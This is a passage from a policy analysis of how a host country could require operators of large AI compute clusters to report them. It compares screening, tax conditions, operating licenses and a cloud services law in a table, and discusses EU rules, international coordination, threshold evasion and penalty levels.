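The AI Act is the main binding standard that a group of host countries shares. It sets the same threshold for model developers in all 27 member states, so Belgium cannot attract a developer from Germany by waiving the tests. But it does not require operators to report clusters, and a member state that added that duty alone would be in the position of country A.

Broader agreements are voluntary or deal with other matters. The New Delhi Declaration from the February 2026 AI summit stresses "industry-led voluntary measures," according to MeriTalk. The American delegation rejected global governance of AI at the same summit, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

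Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that are home to leading technology companies, has the right members for a standard based on chips. According to The National (2026), its stated aims are reliable supply chains, trustworthy systems and economic growth. If its members made cluster reports a condition of supplying chips, they would not need to persuade each host country separately.

In a more ambitious proposal, Trager and co-authors suggested in 2023 that an international body should certify countries instead of companies, much as aviation authorities check whether a country supervises its airlines properly. Certified countries could refuse to sell chips to uncertified countries or to import goods made with those countries' AI. A host that dropped its safety obligations would then lose chips and customers instead of gaining a site. Heim and colleagues expect other governments to join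 an oversight scheme only if it addresses their concerns about privacy and about American influence over data centers on their territory.

According to a Chatham House study cited by Schwab and colleagues, meaningful global coordination is blocked until a cross-border AI crisis occurs. The hacks of summer 2026 prompted an inquiry in Brussels and an accord in Washington, but the two governments responded separately. Schwab and colleagues think countries can close many gaps in their own laws before any international agreement. Of the 20 jurisdictions they studied, 16 already have provisions in at least three of four areas, which include evaluation and incident reporting, though most of those provisions are not binding. A host that copied an existing threshold would make a later agreement easier.

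### Reporting large clusters under each instrument

Suppose a host country wants every operator of a cluster above 10¹⁹ operations per second, about 10,000 H100 chips, to report the cluster's location, capacity and owner within 30 days of switching it on. The operator would have to report again whenever capacity grows by 25%. The country's screening law covers only purchases by foreigners, and its tax break is optional. The table shows which clusters each instrument would reveal.

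| Cluster | Screening undertaking | Tax condition | Operating license | Cloud services law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign company buys an existing site | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Foreign cloud company builds a site and takes the tax break | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Foreign cloud company builds a site and declines the tax break | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Local AI company trains its own models at its own site | No | No | Yes | No |
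| Old local cloud site adds AI chips in 2030 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Foreign cloud company serves local customers from abroad | No | No | No | Yes |

Under screening, the government would learn about only one of the six clusters. If faster chips made the undertaking's threshold useless by 2030, officials would have to ask the investor to accept a new one.

Officials also learn about one cluster through the tax condition. They could update the threshold in the next year's tax rules, and could deny an operator the year's relief if it hadn't reported. If an operator stopped claiming the relief, its reports would stop.

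The license covers all five clusters in the country, including the old site that nobody reviewed when it opened. The regulator could change the threshold for every operator on the same day. A company could split its chips between two buildings to stay below the threshold, so the rule would have to count all the chips that one operator runs within, say, 50 kilometers of each other.

The cloud law covers as many clusters as the license, but not the same ones. It misses the AI company that doesn't rent out capacity. It does cover the foreign operator that serves local customers from a neighboring country, which makes the law harder to escape by moving across the border. The foreign operator and its own government may object to reporting a building outside the country to a government that cannot inspect it.

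An AI model law like the EU's would not produce a cluster report, because it binds developers, not the owners of machines. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed or will pass 10²⁵ operations, but does not have to say which data center it is using.

The host could begin with a license that operates as a registration, so the operator can start work immediately, and give registered sites priority for grid connections. It could add a cloud law later if operators started going to neighboring countries to avoid registering. The penalty has to be large enough to deter operators from hiding clusters. At $100,000 a day, an operator that hid a cluster for two months would owe $6 million, more than the assumed annual cost of $5 million for the full program of reports, logs and audits.
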